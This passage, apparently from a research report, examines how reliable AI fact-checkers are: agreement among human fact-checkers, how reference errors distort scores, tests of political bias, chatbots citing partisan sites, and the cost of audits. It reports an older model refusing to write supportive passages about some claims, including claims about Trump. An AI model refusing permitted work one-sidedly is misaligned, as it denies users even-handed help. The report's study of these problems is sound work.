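This rule is more lenient than a majority vote. If each run has an independent 50% chance of finding a relevant fact, the rule keeps that fact 81% of the time, compared with 50% if three runs had to find it. But it also keeps an error that appears in 20% of runs 26% of the time, compared with 6% under the stricter rule. The two-run rule mainly removes errors that rarely recur. Dietrich's tests don't show whether merging made the fact-checks more accurate, because they concern a later step in which models assess the statement from different points of view.

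Fact-checking staff can also use disagreement between models to choose which claims to check themselves. A commenter on Hacker News described running two cheap models and forwarding the claims on which they disagree. In the Lenz data, this method would send between 24% and 51% of the claims to staff, depending on the pair of models. Staff would not see claims on which both models made the same error.

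Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect some of those errors without reference verdicts. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "bills more than doubled" and "bills did not more than double". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. In the worst case the researchers report, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone proved that at least 11% were. The check can't detect an error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

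## How reliable the human reference verdicts are

A model's accuracy is scored against human reference verdicts, so a wrong verdict lowers the score of a model that judged the claim correctly and raises the score of one that made the same mistake. Researchers test fact-checkers by comparing their verdicts with one another. Frequent disagreement would mean that some reference verdicts are wrong or could easily have gone the other way.

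### How often fact-checkers agree

Fact-checking organisations rarely check the same claim. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that only about one statement in ten was checked by both. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collected 118,112 claims from 39 organisations and found that 7,327 of them (6%) overlapped with another organisation's check. Most claims used to test language models therefore have only one professional verdict, and nobody knows whether another organisation would have reached the same one.

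When two organisations check the same claim, their verdicts match about two times in three. The two fact-checkers Lim studied agreed on 49 of 77 shared statements (64%), according to Altuncu and colleagues. They also cite a study of Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which verdicts matched in 97 of 142 overlapping checks (68%).

The largest comparison, *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), used a program to match the wording of 11,639 checks by Snopes, a site that investigates rumours, with 10,710 by PolitiFact. The program found a PolitiFact counterpart for 749 of the Snopes claims, and both sites gave the same rating to 521 of these (70%). The researchers counted PolitiFact's Pants on Fire as False because Snopes has no such label.

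Organisations can read one another's articles, so published verdicts are not fully independent. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers each researched the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's software had flagged for checking. They could label an article true, misleading or false, or say that they couldn't tell. All three chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Two of them picked at random would agree on 63% of the articles (49.3% + 42.0% ÷ 3), close to the 64.0% that Renault and colleagues found for posts on X. The fact-checkers also scored each article's accuracy, and their scores were less closely correlated for political articles (0.56) than for others (0.69).

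Paid annotators who build datasets agree somewhat more often. When a second group of annotators repeated the work on 100 AVeriTeC claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.619 for the verdicts. This version of kappa assumes that chance would produce each of the four labels equally often, so chance agreement is 25% and the annotators gave the same verdict on 0.25 + 0.619 × 0.75 = 71% of the claims. Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for most of the claims being "refuted", was only 0.503.

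Agreement of 71% is modest given that the annotators could read the published fact-check. The dataset also leaves out some of the hardest claims. About a quarter of all claims needed a second round of annotation, and the team discarded any on which two annotators still disagreed. The pipeline InFact scored 72.4% on AVeriTeC, so it matched the final labels about as often as the annotators matched one another.

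Agreement is higher for narrower questions. *TSVer* (2025) contains 304 claims to check against statistics covering several years, and its annotators reached 0.77 on the same version of kappa, or about 83% agreement.

### Why their verdicts diverge

Lee and colleagues read the 228 pairs of checks with different ratings to find out why they differed.

| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
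| Snopes has labels that PolitiFact lacks, such as Miscaptioned and Satire | 98 |
| Snopes and PolitiFact focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but the key fact was different | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim Unproven, and PolitiFact rated it False | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

In a comparison of 749 matched claims, Snopes and PolitiFact largely agreed, with one real contradiction. That is reassuring for readers of fact-checks but less so for anyone who tests a model, because a test compares only labels. For example, both organisations found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022. Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact chose Mostly False because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up. A model that answered "false" would match Snopes's rating but not PolitiFact's. Even after excluding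 57 pairs that were not really the same claim, only 75% of the ratings were identical.

The one contradiction arose because Snopes and PolitiFact read the same sentence differently. In 2014 Ben Carson, later a member of Trump's cabinet, wrote that anyone involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Both organisations checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to refer to them and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

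A verdict can also depend on when the claim was checked. On April 9, 2021, Snopes rated as Unproven the claim that the rapper DMX had received a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated the claim False and cited the Snopes article.

Organisations also draw the line between neighbouring labels differently. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how severely PolitiFact and the Washington Post rated President Trump's statements during his first term. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The Post almost always gave its worst rating to statements that PolitiFact had called Pants on Fire, but its ratings of statements that PolitiFact had called Half True looked random. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim to have won awards for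 environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land.

Fact-checkers don't treat these ratings as measurements. Poynter (2017) called assigning a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method" in an article that discussed an early version of Lim's study. In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), several fact-checkers found it hard to explain how they reach a verdict, and one spoke of "instinct".

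Fact-checkers agree much more often on whether a claim is broadly true or false than on its exact rating. Of 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, Markowitz and colleagues found only one in the Washington Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading statements. They also took 100 claims that PolitiFact had checked and found that Snopes had checked eight of them and FactCheck.org 21. Neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether a claim was true. These overlaps are small, but they suggest that reference verdicts are more reliable for a test with two labels than for one with six.

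Having only two labels doesn't help experts agree if the claim is vague. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, had experts decide whether claims were true or false, and their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39). One claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could agree on what each government had said and still disagree on whether enough of them had said this to count as "most states".

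People may disagree about a claim even when they have the same evidence. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts judged five health claims using the same research abstracts, and their agreement remained low after several rounds of improvements to the task. Five claims are too few for a general conclusion, and none were political.

Organisations also choose different mixes of claims to check. In Lee and colleagues' data, Snopes rated 29% of its claims True or Mostly True, compared with 11% at PolitiFact, so a model that leans towards "false" would score higher on PolitiFact's archive than on Snopes's.

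### Whether every claim can have a single verdict

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argue that the problem lies in fact-checkers' methods. They treat a statement that contains several facts as a single fact, and they rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. Both practices assume that facts are unambiguous and therefore not open to genuine political debate. If facts are open to interpretation, a verdict may show only that the fact-checker's interpretation differs from the politician's.

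Both claims about data centres that PolitiFact checked in 2026 illustrate the argument. Warren's post gave a wrong figure and implied a partly correct cause, and one label had to cover both. PolitiFact tested Trump's claim about AI's energy needs against projections.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn on outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently, so their criticisms may not apply to specialist fact-checkers. She also presented a study that found fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. Lee and colleagues describe her evidence as hand-picked samples of political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections. Amazeen argued that fact-checking has an important role as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

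In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) replied to Amazeen that agreement among fact-checkers does not show that they are accurate, because fact-checkers who share political biases would also agree. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or disputed causes.

Uscinski is right that agreement between fact-checkers does not prove their verdicts correct, just as a model's consistency does not prove its answers correct. But shared bias is not the only possible explanation for that agreement, and there is some evidence against it. Markowitz and his three co-authors checked ten of Trump's statements without using any fact-checking site. They were unanimous on eight and split three to one on the other two, and their results supported the published verdicts. The four could also share a bias, but they did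 not copy their verdicts from the fact-checkers.

His distinction between kinds of claim is more useful for testing models. Lee and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser in which fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. It is easier to settle whether something exists than what it will cause. Some claims about the future can still have a defensible verdict. PolitiFact could establish that no projection came near Trump's figure without knowing how much energy AI would eventually use.

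The AVeriTeC team partly followed this distinction by discarding predictions that nobody could verify. A test that uses a fact-checker's archive unchanged will contain some claims that don't fit a single label well.

### What reference errors do to a model's score

Suppose there are only two labels, true and false. A model matches the reference verdict if both are right or both are wrong. If *r* is the share of claims on which the reference is right, *m* is the share on which the model is right, and their errors are independent, the expected score is:

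measured agreement = *r* × *m* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *m*)

If the reference is right 90% of the time and the model 95%, measured agreement is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%. The model appears to be wrong on 14% of the claims when it is wrong on 5%, so it looks less accurate than the reference even though it is more accurate. A model that copies the reference scores 100% but is right 90% of the time.

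| Reference is right | Score of a perfect model | Score of a model that is right 95% of the time | Score of a model that is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 78% |
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 71% |

Reference errors also make good and bad models harder to tell apart. The gap between the two models in the right-hand columns shrinks from 10 points with a perfect reference to 6 points when the reference is right 80% of the time.

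Errors that a model shares with the reference distort the scores more, because they can put a worse model above a better one. If a reference is right on 90% of claims, and a model is right on only 85% but repeats all of the reference's mistakes, the two are both right on 85% of claims and both wrong on 10%, so the model scores 95%. The better model with independent errors scored 86%. A model can share the reference's errors because it read the published fact-check, as many did in the PolitiFact test, or because it relied on the same mistaken news reports. Wack and Warren similarly warn that, in their comparison of Grok with Perplexity, errors in the same direction would make agreement look like accuracy.

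A model whose errors are independent of the reference's can't be expected to score higher than the reference's own accuracy, *r*. A higher score is therefore a sign of copying or shared errors, but researchers need an estimate of *r* to use this sign. Two checkers who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of claims with two possible labels, so 82% agreement between real checkers suggests an *r* of about 90%. If the checkers share biases, as Uscinski suspects, this estimate will be too high.

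Errors in the reference verdicts distort measured recall most for the rarer label. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are false and 100 are true, and the reference is wrong on 5% of each group. It will label 95 true claims and 45 false ones "true", 140 in total. A perfect model would call only 95 of those 140 true, so its measured recall for "true" would be 95 ÷ 140 = 68%. GPT-5.4's recall on PolitiFact's true claims was 66%. Reference errors probably don't explain most of that shortfall, because about a third of PolitiFact's favourable ratings would have to be wrong to explain all of it. But they could make the model look worse at recognising true claims than it is.

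### Wrong and ambiguous labels in benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such errors in 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. Each example pairs a statement with a document, and the label records whether the document supports the statement. Making that judgement resembles the last step of automated fact-checking, though few of the examples concern politics.

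The researchers had four models judge every example and kept those where at least one model disagreed with the label. Other model calls then assessed the reasoning, which left 344 examples where the argument against the label seemed convincing. Two of the researchers read each of these and found that 117 labels were wrong, 159 examples were ambiguous, and the model was wrong in only 68. Wrong labels and ambiguous examples together made up 16% of the full set.

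Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and scored nine other models again. The table shows the top five and the lowest-ranked model. MiniCheck is a small model built for this task, and the two R1 models are versions of Qwen and Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Macro F1, original labels | Macro F1, corrected labels | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
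| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.760 | 0.860 | 1 → 1 |
| MiniCheck | 0.734 | 0.812 | 2 → 5 |
| o1 | 0.727 | 0.854 | 3 → 2 |
| R1-Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.708 | 0.829 | 4 → 3 |
| R1-Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.697 | 0.817 | 5 → 4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.590 | 0.672 | 9 → 9 |

MiniCheck went from slightly ahead of o1 to 0.042 behind it. Its earlier lead came partly from the ambiguous examples, on which it scored 0.309 and o1 scored 0.094. Seo and colleagues suspect that each dataset has its own conventions for such examples. A model can score higher by following those conventions without being better at judging evidence.

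The correction may have favoured some models. An example could count as ambiguous only if at least one of the four screening models had disagreed with its label, so models that reason like those four were likely to score badly on the ambiguous examples and gain from their removal. The researchers left the four out of the ranking, but two of them came from OpenAI, which also makes o1. The method also misses any wrong label that all four models agreed with. The 16% does not apply to the original datasets, because the researchers had already filtered out many unverifiable statements.

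Other reviews of disagreements between models and labels had similar results. In *MERMAID* (2026), adjudication upheld the label in only about a third of such cases across three fact-checking datasets. For *NewsBench*, a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that a model had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the model was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained.

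These shares don't give the error rate of a whole dataset, because the reviewers looked only at disagreements. Reviewers who see a model's explanation may also find it persuasive. But the results consistently show that many apparent model errors are at least open to dispute, so a lead of a few points on an uncorrected benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better.

Even with corrected labels, one benchmark would not be enough to judge a fact-checking system, because performance can vary widely between datasets. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on four datasets. The system that did best on scientific claims had a macro F1 of 0.70 on those claims and 0.31 on social media posts about the climate.

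### What better reference verdicts look like

One improvement is to have several people check each claim independently. If three checkers are each right on 90% of two-label claims and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97% of them. The model that is right 95% of the time would then score about 92% against the majority verdicts, instead of 86% against a single checker's. Shared errors would reduce the gain, as they do when models vote. Altuncu and colleagues also note that a simple majority treats all fact-checkers as equally credible, unbiased and thorough, which they may not be.

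Independent checking is expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 1,913 claims from models' answers, and two more people settled the unresolved cases. This cost about $7.50 per claim, or some $14,000 in all. When two other annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, both matched the original label on 94%. They had been given the passage behind the original judgement, so the figure shows that people read the same evidence alike, but not that they would have found the same evidence.

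Researchers should also publish the individual verdicts, because a single final label doesn't show how divided the checkers were. Allen and colleagues used the fact-checkers' verdicts to test groups of 26 ordinary Americans who read only the headline and opening of each article. The groups' ratings classified 82.6% of articles correctly when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74.2% when they were not. Breaking down a language model's results in the same way would show whether it fails on clear cases or mainly on those that divide fact-checkers.

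A reference can also record more than one judgement per claim. *VeriTaS* (2026), a dataset of 36,000 claims, replaces each fact-checker's label with separate ratings for whether any pictures or videos are authentic, whether they are shown in their proper context, whether the claim is true, and whether it omits important context. A true statement that misleads by omission would fail only on the omission rating. Models assigned these ratings by reading the published fact-checks, so the ratings can still repeat a fact-checker's mistake.

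Finally, each verdict needs a date and the evidence behind it. When a model disagrees with the reference, a reader can then work out which is right, or see that the facts have changed. PolitiFact's articles include both, but a dataset that keeps only the claim and the label loses them.

Comparing newsrooms may become harder as the number of fact-checking projects falls. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active projects worldwide in June 2026, down from 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped publishing (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*).

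## Whether model verdicts favour one political side

If a chatbot rates one party's claims false more often than the other's, the model or its sources may be slanted against that party, people may have submitted that party's worst claims, or its politicians may be less accurate. Renault and colleagues found that the Grok and Perplexity bots on X both rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats', which fits any of these explanations.

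Suppose users submit 100 claims from each of two parties, and a model calls 60 of Party A's claims false and 40 of Party B's. Any of the five situations in this invented table would produce those numbers.

| Explanation | False claims among A's 100 | False claims among B's 100 | The model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A is less accurate | 60 | 40 | None |
| The parties are equally accurate, but users submitted A's worst claims | 60 | 40 | None |
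| The model is slanted against A | 50 | 50 | Calls 10 true claims by A false and 10 false claims by B true |
| The model's sources are slanted against A | 50 | 50 | The same errors, which disappear with better sources |
| The model is slanted in favour of A | 70 | 30 | Calls 10 false claims by A true and 10 true claims by B false |

The raw rates don't even show which party a slant favours. A researcher who knows the correct verdicts can separate the first two rows from the rest, but can't tell those two apart without also knowing how people chose the claims. Researchers usually treat fact-checkers' verdicts as the correct ones, though these are open to dispute. If the fact-checkers share the model's slant, the model's slanted verdicts will match theirs and look accurate.

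*Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* examined one part of the selection problem, using data on how often fact-checkers checked each member of Congress. As its title indicates, they checked famous politicians more often, regardless of party. Equal attention to both parties would not rule out biased selection, though, because fact-checkers could still pick weaker claims from one side.

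### Swapping the speaker

Researchers can avoid the problem of selection, and do without reference verdicts, by giving a model the same claim several times and changing only the speaker. If the verdict changes more often than when they repeat an identical prompt, the speaker's identity must be the cause.

AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested current commercial models by varying the speaker's job rather than party. They sent 800 PolitiFact claims to seven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They attributed each claim to an invented social media user who was, for example, a line cook in one version and a company vice-president in another. No model rated claims "false" more often when the user had a lower-status job, and the share of "false" verdicts differed by at most about one percentage point.

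AlDahoul and Zaki tested party labels only on open-weights models, using 552 politically neutral claims. The user's profile said "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or neither. They compared each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made Llama 3.1 70B more suspicious of Republicans relative to Democrats by at most 0.8 percentage points, and Tülu 3 70B by at most 2.6 points. It moved OLMo 2 32B in the opposite direction by at most 1.0 point.

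These figures measure how much post-training changed the gap between the parties, not the size of the gap. The two smaller shifts may mean little, since post-training also changed some models' reactions to an emoji of the user's favourite colour by as much as 1.2 points. AlDahoul and Zaki chose neutral claims to separate the effect of the label from that of the claim's content, so they would have missed a slant that appears only on political claims.

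In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) took 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and removed the names. For each post, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, played 300 invented voters who read it under each leader's name and under no name. Support was measured from −1 (reject) to +1 (support). Compared with no name, naming the Socialist Pedro Sánchez or the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10, and naming Santiago Abascal, of the radical-right party Vox, lowered it by 0.19.

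This shows that a name alone can change a model's response to a political text. But the model was role-playing voters who said what they supported, which is a different task from fact-checking. A keyword search also flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one name. A post that speaks for the government, for example, fits only Sánchez. A test of fact-checking would have the same problem, because "My government cut unemployment" is a different claim when a different politician makes it, so the verdict should sometimes change.

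Two other experiments changed the named source but did not ask for truth verdicts. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four older models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements. All four agreed less when the researchers attributed a statement to a Chinese person. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash explain the positions of German and Dutch parties from supplied texts. The researchers sometimes replaced the party's name with a label such as "Party A". The models were reliable when the text was clear but made more mistakes when it was vague, contradictory or missing, and the pattern of those mistakes shifted with the party label.

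None of these experiments tested whether changing the party label on political claims changes a current commercial chatbot's true-or-false verdicts. AlDahoul and Zaki mention a code repository, created in October 2026, for applying party labels to PolitiFact claims, but report no results from it.

### Matching claims from each side

Another approach is to give a model two equally accurate claims from opposite sides. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of German claims that stated the same fact in words with different political connotations, like "estate tax" and "death tax" in English. A fair checker should give both versions the same verdict. Across six models, judgemental wording affected the verdicts more than political leaning did. A few models showed signs of political bias, and instructing them to be objective did not remove it.

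*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) compared how often models rejected false claims about German parties. When a GPT model knew the correct answer, it rejected 57% of the false claims about the far-right AfD and 52% of those about Die Linke, a left-wing party. These were the two highest rates, so the model may have been more likely to reject false claims about parties at either end of the political spectrum. It is unclear which side such a difference helps, since rejecting a false claim about a party can protect that party.

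The most direct recent comparison of left and right comes from Just Facts, an American research institute that accuses leading chatbots of spreading political falsehoods. *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, August 2026), by the institute's president, James Agresti, describes 100 multiple-choice questions that Just Facts put to the paid versions of four chatbots. Each question targeted a falsehood that Just Facts associated with the left or the right. One asked whether inflation-adjusted government funding per college student had risen since 2000. It had, although Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, leaving out federal money, had claimed that it fell. Another asked whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other country, as President Trump had said. The United States ranked fifth among 36 developed nations.

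| Chatbot | Correct on falsehoods from the right | Correct on falsehoods from the left |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 81% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73% | 84% |

Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. With four chatbots, the chance that at least one gap would be significant by luck is up to about 19%. The samples were also small and uneven. The percentages and the reported total of 74 wrong answers imply 33 questions about falsehoods from the right and 67 about falsehoods from the left, so Gemini's 91% reflects three errors in the 33 questions about the right.

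Just Facts wrote the questions, chose the answer options and decided which answers were correct. It set out its method in advance and published its documentation, so a critic can examine each item. The official data it cites may well support every answer, but the answers also depend on the choice of measure. For example, one question asks in what share of households with children a child goes hungry because of poverty. The correct answer is "less than 1%" only because the question specifies an average day. A count over a whole year would be higher, and a politician who overstated child hunger may have had such a count in mind.

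The two sets of questions may not have been equally hard, so ChatGPT's 19-point gap could partly reflect harder questions about the left's falsehoods. Comparing chatbots is more informative because all four answered the same questions. Grok's gap ran the other way, with a score 11 points lower on falsehoods from the right than on those from the left. The two gaps therefore differ by 30 points, which question difficulty alone can't easily explain. This is good evidence that the two chatbots differ politically in their errors, but it doesn't show which is closer to neutral.

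Forum AI's study of chatbots found the same division. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). However, Forum AI scored answers to questions about the news and did not match true and false claims from each party.

### Comparing errors against a shared reference

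The table of invented results suggests a third design, in which a researcher calculates, for each party, the share of true claims that the model labels false and the share of false claims that it labels true. A real difference in the parties' accuracy would not affect these error rates as long as the claims were similarly difficult. Both sides would have to accept the reference verdicts, or the dispute would be about those verdicts instead.

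Community Notes could serve as a check on model verdicts because X displays a note only if contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. However, X never displays notes confirming that a post is accurate, such as the 2,981 that contributors wrote on posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Displayed notes can therefore show that a model accepted a misleading post but not that it rejected a true one.

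Even errors of the first kind would be scarce. Of the some 9,800 posts that Grok judged accurate, fewer than 200 (under 2%) carried a displayed note calling them misleading. Dividing these by party and topic would leave small groups.

A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could judge each claim, and the researcher could keep only the claims on which both groups agree. This would produce a credible set of reference verdicts but remove the most contested claims, where a political slant seems most likely to appear.

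The test would also need many claims. If a model recognised 90% of one party's true claims and 85% of the other's, a researcher would need about 330 true claims from each party to measure that gap to within five points either way. Only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts are True or Mostly True, so a sample from its archive would need roughly 3,000 claims per party. No published test of a current commercial model appears to report errors by party against a reference that both sides accept.

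### The sources chatbots cite

Even a model with no slant of its own can give slanted verdicts if the pages it reads favour one side. In the test by DeVerna and colleagues, nearly all the outlets the search models cited were reliable, but the mix leaned left. Conservative critics regard such a mix as bias, arguing in a Fox News report that chatbots push information from left-leaning outlets and silence opposing views. David Bozell, president of the Media Research Center, a conservative media-monitoring group, said chatbots "can no longer be considered neutral".

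The mix could also result from a search engine selecting sources for reliability, regardless of politics, if the outlets that a rating company considers reliable lean left on average. Critics can answer that the ratings themselves are biased. Counting citations can't settle this. Researchers would have to give a model the same claim with articles from left-leaning outlets in one version and right-leaning outlets in another, then compare the verdicts.

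The outlets a model cites are also not a reliable sign of its politics. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models about all 35 Senate races daily for the 18 days before the November midterms. Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources. GPT relied heavily on government and campaign websites, while more than half of Claude's citations were to news. Grok used the *New York Times* more than any other news outlet, yet it was the only chatbot that leaned right in the tests by Just Facts and Forum AI.

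Another concern is that chatbots present partisan material as neutral. In September 2026, NewsGuard analysts published an audit in Politico of how chatbots use "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as local news outlets. They chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots questions based on the sites' recent coverage, collecting 24 answers from each chatbot, or 168 in total. As quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), the audit found that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one of the sites, ranging from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that the site was partisan.

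The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts thought this difference might come less from bias in the chatbots than from the left-leaning sites publishing far more often. The combined 48.2% doesn't apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard asked about subjects that these sites had covered. As Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out, NewsGuard sells a browser extension that displays its reliability ratings inside chatbots, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

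NPR found a similar pattern in October with questions about competitive House races. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited a network of such sites in 19 answers, about half the total. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. Local races have little other coverage, so a chatbot checking a claim about McCann's record could rely on a site that exists to promote him. NPR and NewsGuard counted citations and did not ask for verdicts, so neither tested this.

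Slant can also enter when a model writes the evidence. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) asked a small, older model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write one passage supporting a claim and another criticising it. The model refused to write supporting passages more often than critical ones, and some refusals concerned claims about Trump. A program that relied on such passages would sometimes give the model judging a claim only the case against it.

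### Rules on neutrality and OpenAI's own test

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Peters and colleagues note that EU law requires assessments of AI systems that influence elections. In 2026, according to The New Republic, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed treating chatbots steered towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" as possible consumer fraud.

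OpenAI published a test of its own models in October 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

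- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal wording had the strongest effect. OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias.

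The rate among political responses is higher than that last figure because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI also wrote the definition of bias, the questions and the model answers that guided the grader, so the test could miss a slant that the company and its models share. The test left out web search. None of its five faults is a wrong verdict, so a chatbot could score well while calling more of one party's true claims false, as long as it avoided those faults.

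Outside researchers have found larger asymmetries with stricter tests. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about subjects from opposite sides, such as Obama and Reagan, and scored how evenly the models treated each pair. A score of 100% would mean the grader found no difference in framing. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.3 25.2%. These scores measure the size of the asymmetry, not which side it favours. GPT-5.5 was also the grader, though other graders ranked the models in the same order.

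Measurements of political lean depend heavily on the instructions given to the model. According to Hindi (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post analysis in July 2026 reported that ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments on controversial questions, while Gemini offered both sides. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis with GPT-5.5 and at first got similar results. The share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62.0% without the Post's 30-word limit and to 34.0% without any of the Post's instructions. On questions where each side's position had substantial support in its own party, the share was 15.8%, and 81.1% of the answers gave arguments from both sides.

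## Why auditing an automated fact-checker is hard

When someone repeated the Washington Post's test of ChatGPT's political lean with different instructions, the result changed. Tests of chatbots therefore need checking too, as does whatever checks them. Suppose a newspaper uses a model to check politicians' claims and wants to know how often the model is wrong. It could have a second model grade the verdicts, but it would then need to know how often the grader is wrong. It could hire people to check the grader, but professional fact-checkers also make mistakes, and their verdicts differ on about a third of claims. Philosophers call this a regress, a chain in which each answer raises the same question again.

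Logic alone can expose some errors. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes a way to work out which scores a group of graders could have, given only their answers. For example, if two graders disagree on 30 of 100 verdicts, they can't both be right on 90. A newspaper that requires 90% accuracy then knows that at least one of them falls short, but not which one. If the graders agree on everything, the method raises no alarm, and someone still has to check the verdicts against the evidence.

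### What a human audit costs

The most direct audit is to draw a random sample of the checker's verdicts and have people check each claim independently. Rare errors take a large sample to measure. If the error rate is *p* and the auditor wants a 95% margin of error of *e*, the number of claims needed is about:

claims = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

To measure an error rate of 5% with a margin of error of one percentage point, an auditor needs to check about 1,800 claims (3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01²). The table gives the sample sizes for other purposes. The last two would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

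| What the auditor wants to establish | Claims to check |
|---|---|
| An error rate of about 5%, to within three points | 200 |
| An error rate of about 5%, to within one point | 1,800 |
| That the error rate is below 1%, if no errors turn up | 300 |
| That an update raised the error rate from 5% to 10% | 430 for each version |
| That an update raised the error rate from 5% to 6% | 8,100 for each version |

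Finding no errors in a sample of 300 verdicts shows only that a checker's error rate is probably below 1%. A checker that is wrong on 1% of claims would still have a 5% chance of making no errors in the sample (0.99^300). Grok receives thousands of requests for fact-checks a day, so even a 1% error rate would mean dozens of wrong verdicts daily.

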